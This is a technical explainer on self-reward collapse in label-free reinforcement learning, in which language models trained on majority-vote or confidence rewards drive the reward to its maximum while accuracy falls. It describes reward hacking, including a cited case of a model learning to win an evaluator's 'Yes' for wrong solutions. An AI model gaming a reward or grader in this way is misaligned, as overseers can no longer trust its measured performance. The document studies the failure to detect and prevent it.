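# Do regularization and ground-truth data prevent self-reward collapse, or only delay it?

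## What self-reward collapse is, and how to tell prevention from delay

Self-reward collapse is a failure that can occur when a language model trains on a reward computed from its own outputs. The reward approaches its maximum while the model's accuracy falls, and the model often ends up giving the same answer to every question. It occurs in label-free reinforcement learning, a family of methods that score a model by its agreement with itself or its confidence instead of using reference answers. Researchers pursue these methods because correct answers are expensive to collect and, for some problems, unknown.

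Many proposed remedies exist, including penalties that keep the model near its starting point, bonuses for varied answers and small amounts of labelled data. The evidence for a remedy is often a training run that stayed stable while an untreated run collapsed. The remedy may have prevented collapse, or the run may have ended before collapse occurred.

### How a model learns from rewards

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes a response by drawing one token after another, so the same question can yield different responses. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples several responses to each question, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Each adjustment is called a step, and a training run may take hundreds or thousands of steps.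 The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Take the question of how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8. Suppose a model samples eight responses: three end in the answer 8, four in 9 and one in 44. If the program has the reference answer, it gives reward 1 to the three correct responses and 0 to the other five, an average of 0.375. It then subtracts this average from each reward. The correct responses have an advantage of +0.625, the others −0.375. In symbols, the parameters θ of the policy π move in the direction

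$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad A(y)=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(y')],$$

where x is the question, y a response, r(y) its reward and A(y) its advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of a response and a negative one lowers it. If all the sampled responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on that step.

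### Replacing the reference answer

The most common label-free method uses a majority-vote reward. The program takes the most frequent final answer among the sampled responses as the pseudo-label (an answer treated as correct without being checked) and gives reward 1 to every response that matches it. In the example above, the pseudo-label is 9. The four responses that end in 9 now have an advantage of +0.5 and the three correct ones have −0.5, so the step pushes the model away from the right answer. When the majority is right, the rule rewards exactly the same responses that a reference answer would.

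The method therefore depends on the majority answer being right more often than a single response, which is frequently true of mathematics problems at the start of training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between generation and verification, meaning that a rule for choosing among a model's answers is more accurate than the model's average answer. The paper's method, Self-Rewarded Training, recomputes the majority vote at every step, so the pseudo-labels change as the model does.

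Other methods reward confidence directly and need no vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several, including:

- self-certainty, which averages over the response how far the model's next-token probabilities lie from a uniform distribution;
- negative entropy, which is highest when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each position;
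- the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

None of these quantities depends on whether the answer is correct.

Even so, label-free training often works well for a time. Shafayat and colleagues compared majority-vote rewards with reference answers on three sets of mathematics problems, and measured accuracy on three separate competition tests. On MATH and past papers from the American AIME competition, majority-vote training essentially matched the best accuracy from reference answers. On the harder DAPO set, it achieved about 75% of the final performance of training with reference answers. At its peak, it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) likewise reports that label-free training often recovers most of the gain from true rewards, although training on correct answers still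 ends ahead. Any account of collapse has to allow for this early success, because a remedy that prevents collapse by preventing learning has little value.

### What collapse looks like

The standard example is the run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems, most of them from a website for competition training. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 responses sampled for each. Test accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with reference answers, but it peaked at around 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the run with reference answers kept improving.

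At 16 problems a step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the peak came roughly halfway through the first pass. Because the model was still training on new problems then, memorising repeated questions cannot explain the fall.

As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward rose suddenly, and so did the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution is from the original model's. The model was getting better at earning the reward, and in doing so it had moved far from the original model.

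By step 1,200 the responses had stopped making sense. Before training, the model had begun a reasonable derivation for the question about perfect squares. Afterwards its entire response was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed answer 1. Shafayat and colleagues found that every prompt produced incoherent text and the answer 1. The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so it did nothing to keep the rest of the text coherent.

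A collapsed model can still write sensible reasoning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller general-purpose model, on science questions with the majority-vote reward. They print two of its responses from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derives the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and friction. It then gives 0 as its final answer to both questions. Every sampled response agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward. Checking only whether the reasoning looked sensible would have missed the failure.

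Similar problems have appeared in other runs. Shafayat et al. also saw a collapse on DAPO with the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, and another on MATH when they trained for more than two passes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority-vote training in three further Qwen models. He et al. tuned four training settings across five label-free rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and nearly all the combinations eventually degraded. They then combined the most stabilising choices in one long run, which collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

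The symptoms differ with the reward. In the same experiments, rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since each extra token lowers that probability. Entropy-based rewards led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more gradually.

Collapse requires both a reward near its maximum and a fall in true accuracy, so a high self-assigned reward does not prove it. Shafayat and colleagues also applied their method directly to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer each time, and the reward approached its ceiling, but accuracy stayed high. Measuring true accuracy requires correct answers, even if training never uses them.

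### Fixed points and basins

Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model which gives the same response to every prompt earns the highest possible majority-vote reward. This makes collapse possible but doesn't explain why training leads to it, since a model that consistently gave the right answer to each question would earn just as much. Two ideas from the study of dynamical systems help predict which outcome a run will reach and whether a remedy changes it.

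A fixed point is a policy at which the expected training update is zero. A model that always gives the same answer to a question is at, or very near, a fixed point for that question, whether the answer is right or wrong. All its samples earn reward 1, so all the advantages are zero and the reward produces no update. A fixed point is stable if training brings nearby policies back to it, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if small departures from it grow.

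The basin of a fixed point is the set of starting policies from which training reaches it. Two models trained on the same questions with the same reward can therefore reach different fixed points if they start in different basins.

Real training is also partly random, because each step uses a limited sample of questions and responses. A policy near the edge of a basin can therefore cross that edge by chance.

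### Four things a fix can do

A fix can delay collapse without preventing it. The simplest example is reducing the size of each training step, so the model follows much the same path more slowly. This helps someone who plans to stop at peak performance anyway, but continued training still leads to collapse.

A fix can move the end state of training. Suppose an untreated model ends up assigning a probability close to 1 to a wrong answer, while a treated model settles at 0.9 and can stay there indefinitely. The treated model avoids complete collapse, but its majority vote is still wrong nearly every time. Whether the fix is an improvement depends on how far it moves the end state.

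A fix can shrink the basin of attraction, so that fewer starting policies lead to collapse. The collapsed state still exists, and a model that reaches it stays there. A model with good initial answers may be safe for as long as training lasts, but a weaker model can still collapse, and so can the same model after an unlucky series of steps.

Finally, a fix can remove the collapsed state or make it unstable. Training then moves the model away from that state, even if the model has already collapsed.

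In an ideal experiment, the four effects would produce the following results.

| Effect of the fix | Very long run from a fresh model | Increasing the strength of the fix | Restart from a collapsed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the approach | Collapses late | Collapse comes later still | Stays collapsed |
| Moves the end state | Settles at a steady level | The level shifts | Drifts to the new level and stops |
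| Shrinks the basin | Stays healthy from some starts, collapses from others | More starts stay healthy | Stays collapsed |
| Removes the end state | Stays healthy | No collapse above some threshold | Recovers |

One fix may have several of these effects. For example, a weak bonus for varied answers might only move the end state, while a strong one might remove it.

### Why a short stable run is not enough

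In a short run, all four effects can make accuracy rise and stay up. Suppose the drift towards collapse starts at one ten-thousandth of its final size and grows exponentially, so that the untreated model collapses at step 500. A fix that halves the growth rate postpones collapse to step 1,000. At step 600, the treated model has moved only 2.5% of the way to collapse. On a 30-question test, that is less than one question, which is well within the noise. The accuracy plot would be flat, as it would be if the fix had removed the collapsed state completely.

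Published results can be misleading in the same way. The standard run length in the study by Rahman and colleagues was 496 steps. Their science run with majority voting made temporary gains and collapsed only after 500 steps, so it could have looked successful if it had stopped at the standard length.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a second case, in which the reward comes from an evaluator's answers to questions about a solution, such as whether it is correct. The experimenters deliberately kept training long after accuracy had levelled off and training looked finished. Accuracy then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "Yes" for incorrect solutions.

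The wording of results can also blur the distinction between prevention and delay. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO for three passes and saw no collapse. They describe this as preventing the failure in one place and delaying it in another, and add that it could still occur with more training. Three passes through a third of the problems take about as many steps as one pass through all of them, roughly 1,090 at the usual 16 problems a step. That is only about twice the number of steps at which accuracy on the full set began to fall, so a moderate delay in collapse would be enough to explain the result.

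### Evidence that separates the effects

The treated run needs to last much longer than the untreated model takes to collapse, and experimenters have to measure that time for the same model and settings because it varies a great deal. He et al. define a collapse step as the point at which the self-assigned reward agrees with the true reward less than 1% of the time. With settings chosen to hasten collapse, seven models reached that point after 14 to 195 steps, so whether 600 steps is a long run depends on the model. If a treated run lasts ten times as long as the untreated one and shows no drift in accuracy, divergence from the original model or the share of identical answers, mere delay is unlikely, though still possible.

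Repeating the run with different random seeds matters most when a fix has shrunk the basin, because chance then decides some of the outcomes. A few repeats are weak evidence. If a fix still allows collapse in 30% of runs, three runs will all stay healthy about a third of the time, and it takes nine runs to bring that probability below 5%. He and colleagues used three seeds to compare small training sets, and the runs with 32 questions never collapsed while those with 512 always did. This is good evidence that the number of questions matters over the 600 steps they trained for, but weaker evidence about what happens later, because their most stable run on the full set took around 1,000 steps to fail.

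You can learn little about how a fix works at other strengths by testing it at only one. The DAPO run and the science run described above both used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. This penalty is subtracted from the training objective and grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. Both runs collapsed, so the weight was too small in those settings, but it remains unknown whether a weight of 0.1 would only have slowed the decline or would have changed where it ended. Answering that requires a series of runs at increasing strengths. A steady increase in the time to collapse suggests that the fix slows the decline. A shift in the final level suggests that it moves the end state, and a sudden change in outcome suggests that a fixed point has disappeared or that a basin boundary has moved past the starting model.

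Restarting from a collapsed model is the most informative of these tests because it can distinguish a fix that removes the collapsed state from one that only makes it harder to reach. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes such a test with a small Qwen model that answers 64 multiple-choice questions by choosing one of ten letters. The experimenters added a bonus for spread-out answers. Under one version of the training rule, a model that started with varied answers did not collapse, but a model that had already collapsed stayed collapsed. Only a stronger bonus got it out of the collapsed state. Testing only the fresh model would not have shown that the collapsed state still existed under the weaker bonus.

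Restarts from a collapsed model also need to run for a long time, because the model almost never samples anything except its one answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.999, a set of 32 responses includes an alternative only about 3% of the time, and otherwise the reward provides no training signal. The model can therefore stay collapsed long after a fix has made that state unstable. Gradually raising the fix's strength during training helps by showing the strength at which the model begins to leave. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* used such slow increases with a related reward, and in four seeds the model left the collapsed state at the predicted strength or within one evaluation of it.

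Removing a suspected cause of collapse can also help distinguish prevention from delay. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, argues that collapse spreads through a shared direction, a change in the model's parameters that moves the answers to many questions the same way. In a small Transformer (the type of network that underlies current language models), removing this direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. This reversal links collapse to the shared direction and makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. However, the experiment shows that the model remains stable without the direction only for the number of steps tested.

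## Where training ends when nothing is done

To judge what a fix changes, you need to know where training ends without one. The case of a single question with two possible answers can be solved exactly, and it shows how a model can receive full reward for a wrong answer. To explain why the model ends up giving the same answer to many questions, you also need to consider the parameters those questions share.

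### One question with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, and the language model gives the correct one with probability p. Training adjusts the logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit is zero when p = 1/2, positive when the correct answer is more likely, and negative when the wrong one is.

At each step the program samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority. If all three agree, every advantage is zero and z does not change. If they split two to one, each majority answer has an advantage of +1/3 and the other has −2/3. The policy gradient then moves z towards the majority answer by 2/9 of the step size, whatever the value of p.

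The expected update therefore depends only on how often each split occurs. Two correct answers out of three have probability 3p²(1 − p), and one correct answer has probability 3p(1 − p)². The difference between these probabilities, multiplied by 2/9, is two-thirds of

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Ding finds the same function for three common versions of the algorithm, apart from a constant factor that changes only the speed of training. The calculations below omit this factor.

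F is zero at p = 0, p = 1/2 and p = 1, so these are the fixed points. The expected update is positive when p is above 1/2 and negative when p is below it, which moves p away from 1/2 and toward 1 or 0. The fixed point at 1/2 is therefore unstable, and the other two are stable. With more than three samples, the formula for F changes but its sign does not, so the same three fixed points remain.

If a model starts at p = 0.6, the majority of three samples is correct 64.8% of the time. The expected update is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, and p rises towards 1. If the model starts at p = 0.4, the expected update is −0.048, and p falls towards 0. In both cases the average reward starts at 0.76 and approaches 1, so the reward does not distinguish a model learning the right answer from one learning the wrong answer.

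The model approaches certainty slowly. If t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, then p changes at the rate p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1). Starting from 0.6, p reaches 0.9 at t ≈ 22, 0.99 at t ≈ 122 and 0.999 at t ≈ 1,030. Progress slows because almost every vote is unanimous once the model is nearly certain, and unanimous votes provide no signal.

### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues prove a similar result for questions with any number of possible answers. They first ask what would happen if the current pseudo-label stayed fixed and training ran to completion with a KL penalty of weight β. They measure this penalty from the current policy, so it limits the size of each move without pulling the model back to where it began. If p is now the probability of the majority answer, the completed move would take it to a value p* that satisfies

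$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A real update covers only part of the distance from p to p*. The step efficiency, η_k, is the fraction covered in iteration k.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability, p, rises at every iteration. He et al. conclude that p converges geometrically to 1, with each iteration eventually multiplying the remaining error, 1 − p, by e^(−1/β). The final model produces only responses that end in the initial majority answer, and those responses keep their initial relative probabilities.

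The proof in He et al.'s appendix supports a weaker statement. Near p = 1, each iteration multiplies the error by 1 − η_k(1 − e^(−1/β)), which equals the stated rate of e^(−1/β) only for a full update (η_k = 1). The appendix acknowledges that the stated rate is for this ideal case. With β = 0.5, a full update removes about 86% of the remaining error, while an update with η_k = 0.01 removes about 0.9%.

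The majority share can rise at every step without approaching 1. For example, the sequence 0.6, 0.65, 0.675, 0.6875 and so on keeps rising but never passes 0.7. A learning rate η_k that shrinks quickly enough could produce such a sequence. The limit of 1 therefore depends on the appendix's stronger assumption that η_k never falls below some fixed positive value.

One inequality in the proof also needs correcting. It gives an upper bound on the factor by which the error shrinks, but the bound holds only in the limit of zero error. The factor falls as the error does, so using its value at the start of training as the bound fixes the inequality without changing the conclusion.

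The two-answer model does not satisfy the stronger assumption but still converges to 1. Near 1, each update reduces the remaining distance by an amount proportional to its square, so that distance falls like 1/t, slower than any geometric rate. Majority voting alone therefore does not guarantee geometric convergence.

He and colleagues used the majority-vote reward to train on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per step. Convergence was faster than 1/t. The share of the most frequent answer rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% in 50 steps, and that answer never changed. For one problem, the share of responses with any other answer was 6.9%, 3.9%, 2.3%, 1.5% and 1.0% at steps 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, falling by about a third or more every five steps.

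Using 1,024 responses makes the first assumption easy to satisfy. In the two-answer model with p = 0.6, a vote of 1,024 samples almost never picks the less likely answer. He and colleagues use eight samples in ordinary training, and a vote of that size picks the less likely answer about 29% of the time, with ties broken at random. The theorem therefore describes questions with a clear leading answer well, but it leaves out the chance events that can decide a close one.

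### Training on one question at a time

He and colleagues also tested whether label-free training corrects a model's mistakes or only makes it more certain of them. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen mathematics problems, for 100 passes with eight responses per pass. Before and during training, they checked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

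For 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more confident. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

The reward in this test was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, a measure of confidence that involves no vote. The result supports the general idea of sharpening but does not directly test the theorem about majority voting. The three changes do not contradict the theorem, because the greedy answer can differ from the answer the reward favours. In the two problems that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward response was usually right. In the problem that got worse, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

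A sample of 25 problems is also too small to show precisely how often such changes occur. Three changes out of 25 is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%.

### Why sharpening alone does not lower accuracy

Sharpening explains the early gains of label-free training but not the later fall. For example, a model might be trained on 100 two-answer questions that do not affect one another. If it initially gives the correct answer with probability 0.6 on 80 of them and 0.4 on the other 20, its average accuracy is 56%. If every question sharpens to its initial majority answer, accuracy rises to 80% and stays there. The model settles on the wrong answer to 20 questions, but it never loses a majority answer that was correct.

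Collapse requires the correct answer to a question to lose its lead, and training on other questions can cause this because the same parameters produce all the answers. He and colleagues sampled responses to 1,024 questions once, then kept the resulting pseudo-labels fixed for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero, so the damage spread well beyond the answers that the pseudo-labels had rewarded.

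The timing of the collapse on DAPO supports the same conclusion. Accuracy began to fall during the first pass through the data, before training could have repeatedly sharpened the model's answers to individual questions.

### A direction that all questions share

Ding adds shared parameters to the two-answer model in the simplest way. There are now N questions, and z_i is the logit of the answer "yes" to question i, whether or not yes is correct:

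$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Each question i has its own number u_i, all questions share the number v, and λ is how strongly v affects each question. In a language model, this shared direction could be a preference for a particular number.

If each update uses questions drawn at random, the expected change in a logit is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}F(z_i)+\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all the questions. The first term is the question's own sharpening. It carries the factor 1/N because training adjusts u_i only when question i comes up. The second term comes from v, which every question adjusts. It contains λ twice, because λ scales both the signal that reaches v and the effect of v on the answers. Adding questions slows the first term but not the second.

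The second term may be zero at first. Suppose the probability of yes is 0.6 for half the questions and 0.4 for the other half. Their updates are +0.048 and −0.048, which average to zero.

Now suppose that chance raises every logit by 0.1. The two probabilities of yes become 0.624 and 0.424, and the updates become +0.058 and −0.037. The average update is about +0.011, which pushes the answer to every question further towards yes, so a small accidental preference begins to reinforce itself.

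The same accidental shift fades if the model is already confident. It moves starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.909 and 0.109. The updates become +0.068 and −0.076, so the average now pushes back towards no. The change from growth to decay occurs where F is largest, at a logit of ln(2 + √3) ≈ 1.317 or a probability of about 0.79. Updates get stronger as confidence rises to that level and weaker as it rises further.

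The outcome depends on how much the shared preference grows before the model becomes confident in its preferred answer to each question. The shared preference stops growing once that confidence passes 0.79. With more questions, confidence on each one takes longer to reach that level, so the shared preference has more time to grow.

### The critical number of questions

Dividing the growth rate of the shared preference by the rate of individual sharpening removes time from the calculation. While the questions move from their initial confidence to the 0.79 level, a small shared shift grows by a factor of

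$$\left(\frac{F^*}{F(a)}\right)^{\lambda^2N}.$$

Collapse occurs if this factor is large enough to turn random noise into a shift that changes answers. In Ding's simulations, the threshold is at about

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N_c is the critical number of training questions, at which half the runs collapse.
- λ is the strength of the shared direction.
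- a is the initial confidence, measured as the size of each question's logit, so half the questions start at +a and half at −a.
- F(a) is the value of F at that starting confidence.
- F* is the largest value of F, 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.0962, at a logit of 1.317.

If λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the preferred answer starts with a probability of 0.622, so F(a) ≈ 0.0576. The ratio F*/F(a) is 1.67 and its logarithm is 0.514, which gives N_c ≈ 2.6/(0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 506. The shared shift grows by a factor of only 1.67 with 100 questions and about 13 with 500. With 2,000, the formula gives a factor of about 29,000, far more than collapse requires.

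In simulations with these settings, the fitted value is about 536, within 6% of the formula. This agreement is partly expected, because Ding estimated the constant 2.6 from the same set of simulations. The theory predicts only that the constant depends logarithmically on the size of the initial noise. Twelve series of simulations provide a harder test. Their fitted critical sizes ranged from 60 to 8,740 questions, while the constant needed to match each one stayed between 2.1 and 3.6.

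In these simulations, the initial majority was correct on 80% of the questions. Well below the critical size, accuracy stayed near 80%. Well above it, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because the model gave the same answer to every question and that answer was right half the time. Near the critical size, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not; sampling noise determined the outcome within about the first 100 passes through the questions.

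This is a difference in where training ends. Ding trained some models below the critical size for ten times as long, and they remained healthy. Models that began above the 0.79 level also remained healthy, even with far more questions or much stronger coupling. Across 18 settings with 16 random seeds each, those confident models did not change their answer to any question.

The collapsed state exists even without the shared direction, but the shared direction enlarges its basin of attraction until typical starting models fall inside it. Ding's explanation matches the finding that language models trained on few questions stay stable while those trained on many collapse. However, the formula gives a critical size for a language model only if its λ is known.

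Other training choices also change the threshold. With GRPO, a common algorithm that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question, the threshold rises from 548 questions at three samples per question to 876 at eight and 1,557 at 16. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update, makes the threshold about nine times larger at the coupling strength where Ding compared optimisers.

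A network can also learn something that makes it more confident in its preferred answer to each of many questions. This speeds up sharpening and leaves less time for a shared preference to grow. Ding adds this effect to the model with a second coupling of strength μ. With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the predicted critical size becomes infinite at μ ≈ 0.044. In simulations with μ of at least 0.05 and up to 32,768 questions, no run collapsed.

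### Tests in a small Transformer

A real network has many shared directions, and their strengths can change during training. To test how much of the theory still holds under these conditions, Ding trained small Transformers to decide whether the first three digits of a six-digit input add up to more than the last three. Ding first trained the networks briefly on correct answers, to between 82% and 92% accuracy, and then switched to majority voting.

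One group of networks had an ordinary output. Another group ran each input twice, the second time with its two halves swapped, and used the difference between the outputs. This design suits the task because swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer. It also cancels any general preference for yes, because that preference appears in both outputs.

Without this shared preference, the network never collapsed in Ding's 168 runs, which used up to 2,048 questions and included some very uncertain starting models. He then gave the same design an adjustable preference that affected every answer equally. At the two highest strengths, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

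The ordinary network also behaved broadly as the theory predicts. With one starting model, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, while all six collapsed with 512 or more. More random answers at the start led to more collapses. For that model, raising the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 1 to 2 to 3 increased collapses from 29 to 34 to 37 out of 42 runs.

The numerical predictions were much less successful. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before label-free training, put them into a simulation and compared the predicted risk of collapse with what happened. For each combination of network, settings and number of questions, he checked whether the simulation correctly put the chance of collapse above or below 50%. It did so in 71% of cases, while predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%.

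The simulation did better at ranking risk. Given a run that collapsed and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsing run about 87% of the time, but most of this success came from identifying the networks with no shared preference. Its risk estimates were too low, averaging 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. The network collapsed in 43 combinations where the simulation predicted stability, and the opposite error occurred once.

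One ordinary network started with such confident answers that the formula predicted almost no growth of the shared preference, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. High initial confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that a real network will avoid collapse, although it does in the two-answer model.

Part of the reason is that couplings change as a network learns. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass. This does not explain the failures in the ordinary networks, whose couplings changed much less. Those networks also have other shared directions. When Ding used an entropy bonus to keep yes and no balanced, another direction took over and accuracy still fell to chance. He did not test pretrained language models, so the size of the effect in them is unknown.

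### Wrong answers that lock in early

Sampling noise also matters within a single question. In the two-answer model, the correct answer wins a three-sample vote 35.2% of the time when its probability is 0.4, 2.8% when it is 0.1, and 0.7% when it is 0.05. A few unlucky votes can therefore decide the outcome early in training but would hardly matter later.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the probability that the answer in second place overtakes the leader and wins. For an isolated question with two leading answers and small training steps, it is approximately

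$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here g is the initial gap between the two answers' logits, η is the effective step size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant σ̄ measures how much voting noise builds up before the gap becomes too large to reverse.

For two answers and three samples, their definition gives σ̄ = 2/3. With η = 0.1, a two-to-one vote moves the gap by about 0.044. A model that starts at p = 0.6 then has about a 3% chance of ending on the other answer. The chance is 17% from p = 0.55 and 35% from p = 0.52. The boundary at p = 1/2 is therefore sharp only for the average update. Smaller steps reduce the chance of crossing it because the noise averages out over many small updates.

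Hwang and colleagues tested their account on three language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The models answered ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and were trained with a majority-vote reward until one letter reached a probability of 95%. In some experiments, the researchers kept training on sets of questions for 300 steps. The winning letter did not change afterwards on any of the 1,792 questions that had reached 95%.

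They also describe earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who observed a period early in training when the correct answer is still present, but only as a minority. After this period, a wrong majority is nearly irreversible.

An early lead predicts the winner less reliably in a real network than in the two-answer model. When less popular answers lose votes, their logits fall, and because the answers share parameters, this can pull down one leading answer more than the other. The dividing line then moves away from an equal split, and the runner-up may even become the likely winner. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training and used them to simulate each question. The simulations predicted the outcomes better than a statistical model they had fitted to the actual outcomes using the initial gap, highest probability and entropy.

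Training on several questions together adds to the effect. In sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of questions, close to the predicted 67%, compared with 83% without shared training. Which answer wins therefore depends on the other questions in the set as well as on the question's own starting probabilities. These experiments used single-letter answers and no KL penalty, and the results may not hold for long mathematical solutions.

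### Why wrong votes can still help

Label-free training often improves a model even when some of the majority votes it uses as pseudo-labels are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains that each update adds up the gradients from many questions, so one incorrect pseudo-label has little influence on its own. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

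The effect of wrong votes depends on whether they push the parameters in a common direction. Suppose a fraction ε of B questions has a wrong pseudo-label. If the resulting errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows like √(εB), as does the distance covered in a random walk of εB steps. Correct gradients share a direction, so their sum grows like B. In large batches, the errors are therefore small in comparison, even if many votes are wrong.

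Shared errors do not cancel in this way. In a large batch, the size of the misdirected part relative to the correct update approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

where s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the correct gradients for one question, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely each kind aligns across questions. A larger batch cannot reduce this remainder.

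An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base compared random reward errors with errors that depended on response length. The researchers took the correct rewards for a fixed set of responses and reversed about 20% of them. Reversing rewards at random left the expected update pointing in the right direction. When they instead reversed the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, the update's cosine with the correct update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Reversing 31% of rewards by this rule gave a cosine of −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

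Majority-vote errors resembled random ones. In five models, the expected majority-vote update had the same direction as the expected correct update, within measurement uncertainty. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer and both right and wrong responses. The update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of these questions, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

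This help also reached questions outside the training set. Of 134 difficult test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those had a correct one after 20 steps, about three times the rate expected from drawing new samples. A wrong majority answer is therefore not always permanent, especially early on, when training on other questions can correct it.

He et al. found a similar effect in a more extreme setting. They selected six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained a separate model on each. Training reinforced the wrong answers but also corrected the greedy answers to two other problems. Those two were a favourable choice, because they had improved when the model trained on them directly. The experiment shows that such help is possible but gives little idea of how common it is.

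The result about batches is also compatible with collapse. It concerns one update at a time, and the main training run lasted only 20 steps, while accuracy on DAPO peaked after several hundred. Even in that short run, training on correct answers raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on the full set of 500 test problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority-vote answers raised it to 77.2%.

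The errors also shared a slight common direction over time. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, against 0.001 for a random reward, and their sum grew a little faster than the sum of unrelated errors would. In Ding's model, a shared preference also starts small and needs time to grow, so useful updates at step 20 do not rule out collapse at step 500. If the errors align before accuracy falls, measuring their direction throughout a longer run should reveal the alignment.

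## KL penalties toward a reference model

A KL penalty holds the policy near a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before training. Whether it can prevent collapse depends on its weight and on whether the reference model stays fixed.

With reward r and weight β, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from the policy. If a question has two answers and training raises the probability of one from 0.6 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With β = 0.001, that costs 0.00023, while a response that matches the majority earns 1.

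### Frozen and updated references

Suppose first that the pseudo-label never changes. If z_ref is the log-odds of the favoured answer under the reference, the earlier formula for a completed update becomes

$$z^*=z_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac1\beta.$$

With a frozen reference, z_ref stays at its initial value, so this is the end point however long training lasts. If the favoured answer starts at a probability of 0.6 and β = 0.5, it ends at 0.917.

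When the reference is updated after each round to match the current policy, the next round can add another 1/β to the log-odds. In the same example, the probability is at most 0.917 after one round, 0.988 after two and 0.998 after three. After k rounds the limit on the log-odds is z_0 + k/β, which grows indefinitely.

The sharpening theorem of He and colleagues uses a KL penalty toward the current policy, so it applies only when the reference is updated. Its limit of 1 does not apply to a frozen reference, where the log-odds cannot settle above z_0 + 1/β. This is easy to miss because the theorem expresses the final policy in terms of π_ref, which there means the initial model.

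A penalty measured from the current policy also has no effect on the first gradient step, because a policy's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, and the gradient at a minimum is zero. If a program takes one step per batch and then updates the reference, β makes no difference. The default runs in the same paper used no KL penalty, so the theorem's β describes how far an update could go and doesn't correspond to a setting in those runs.

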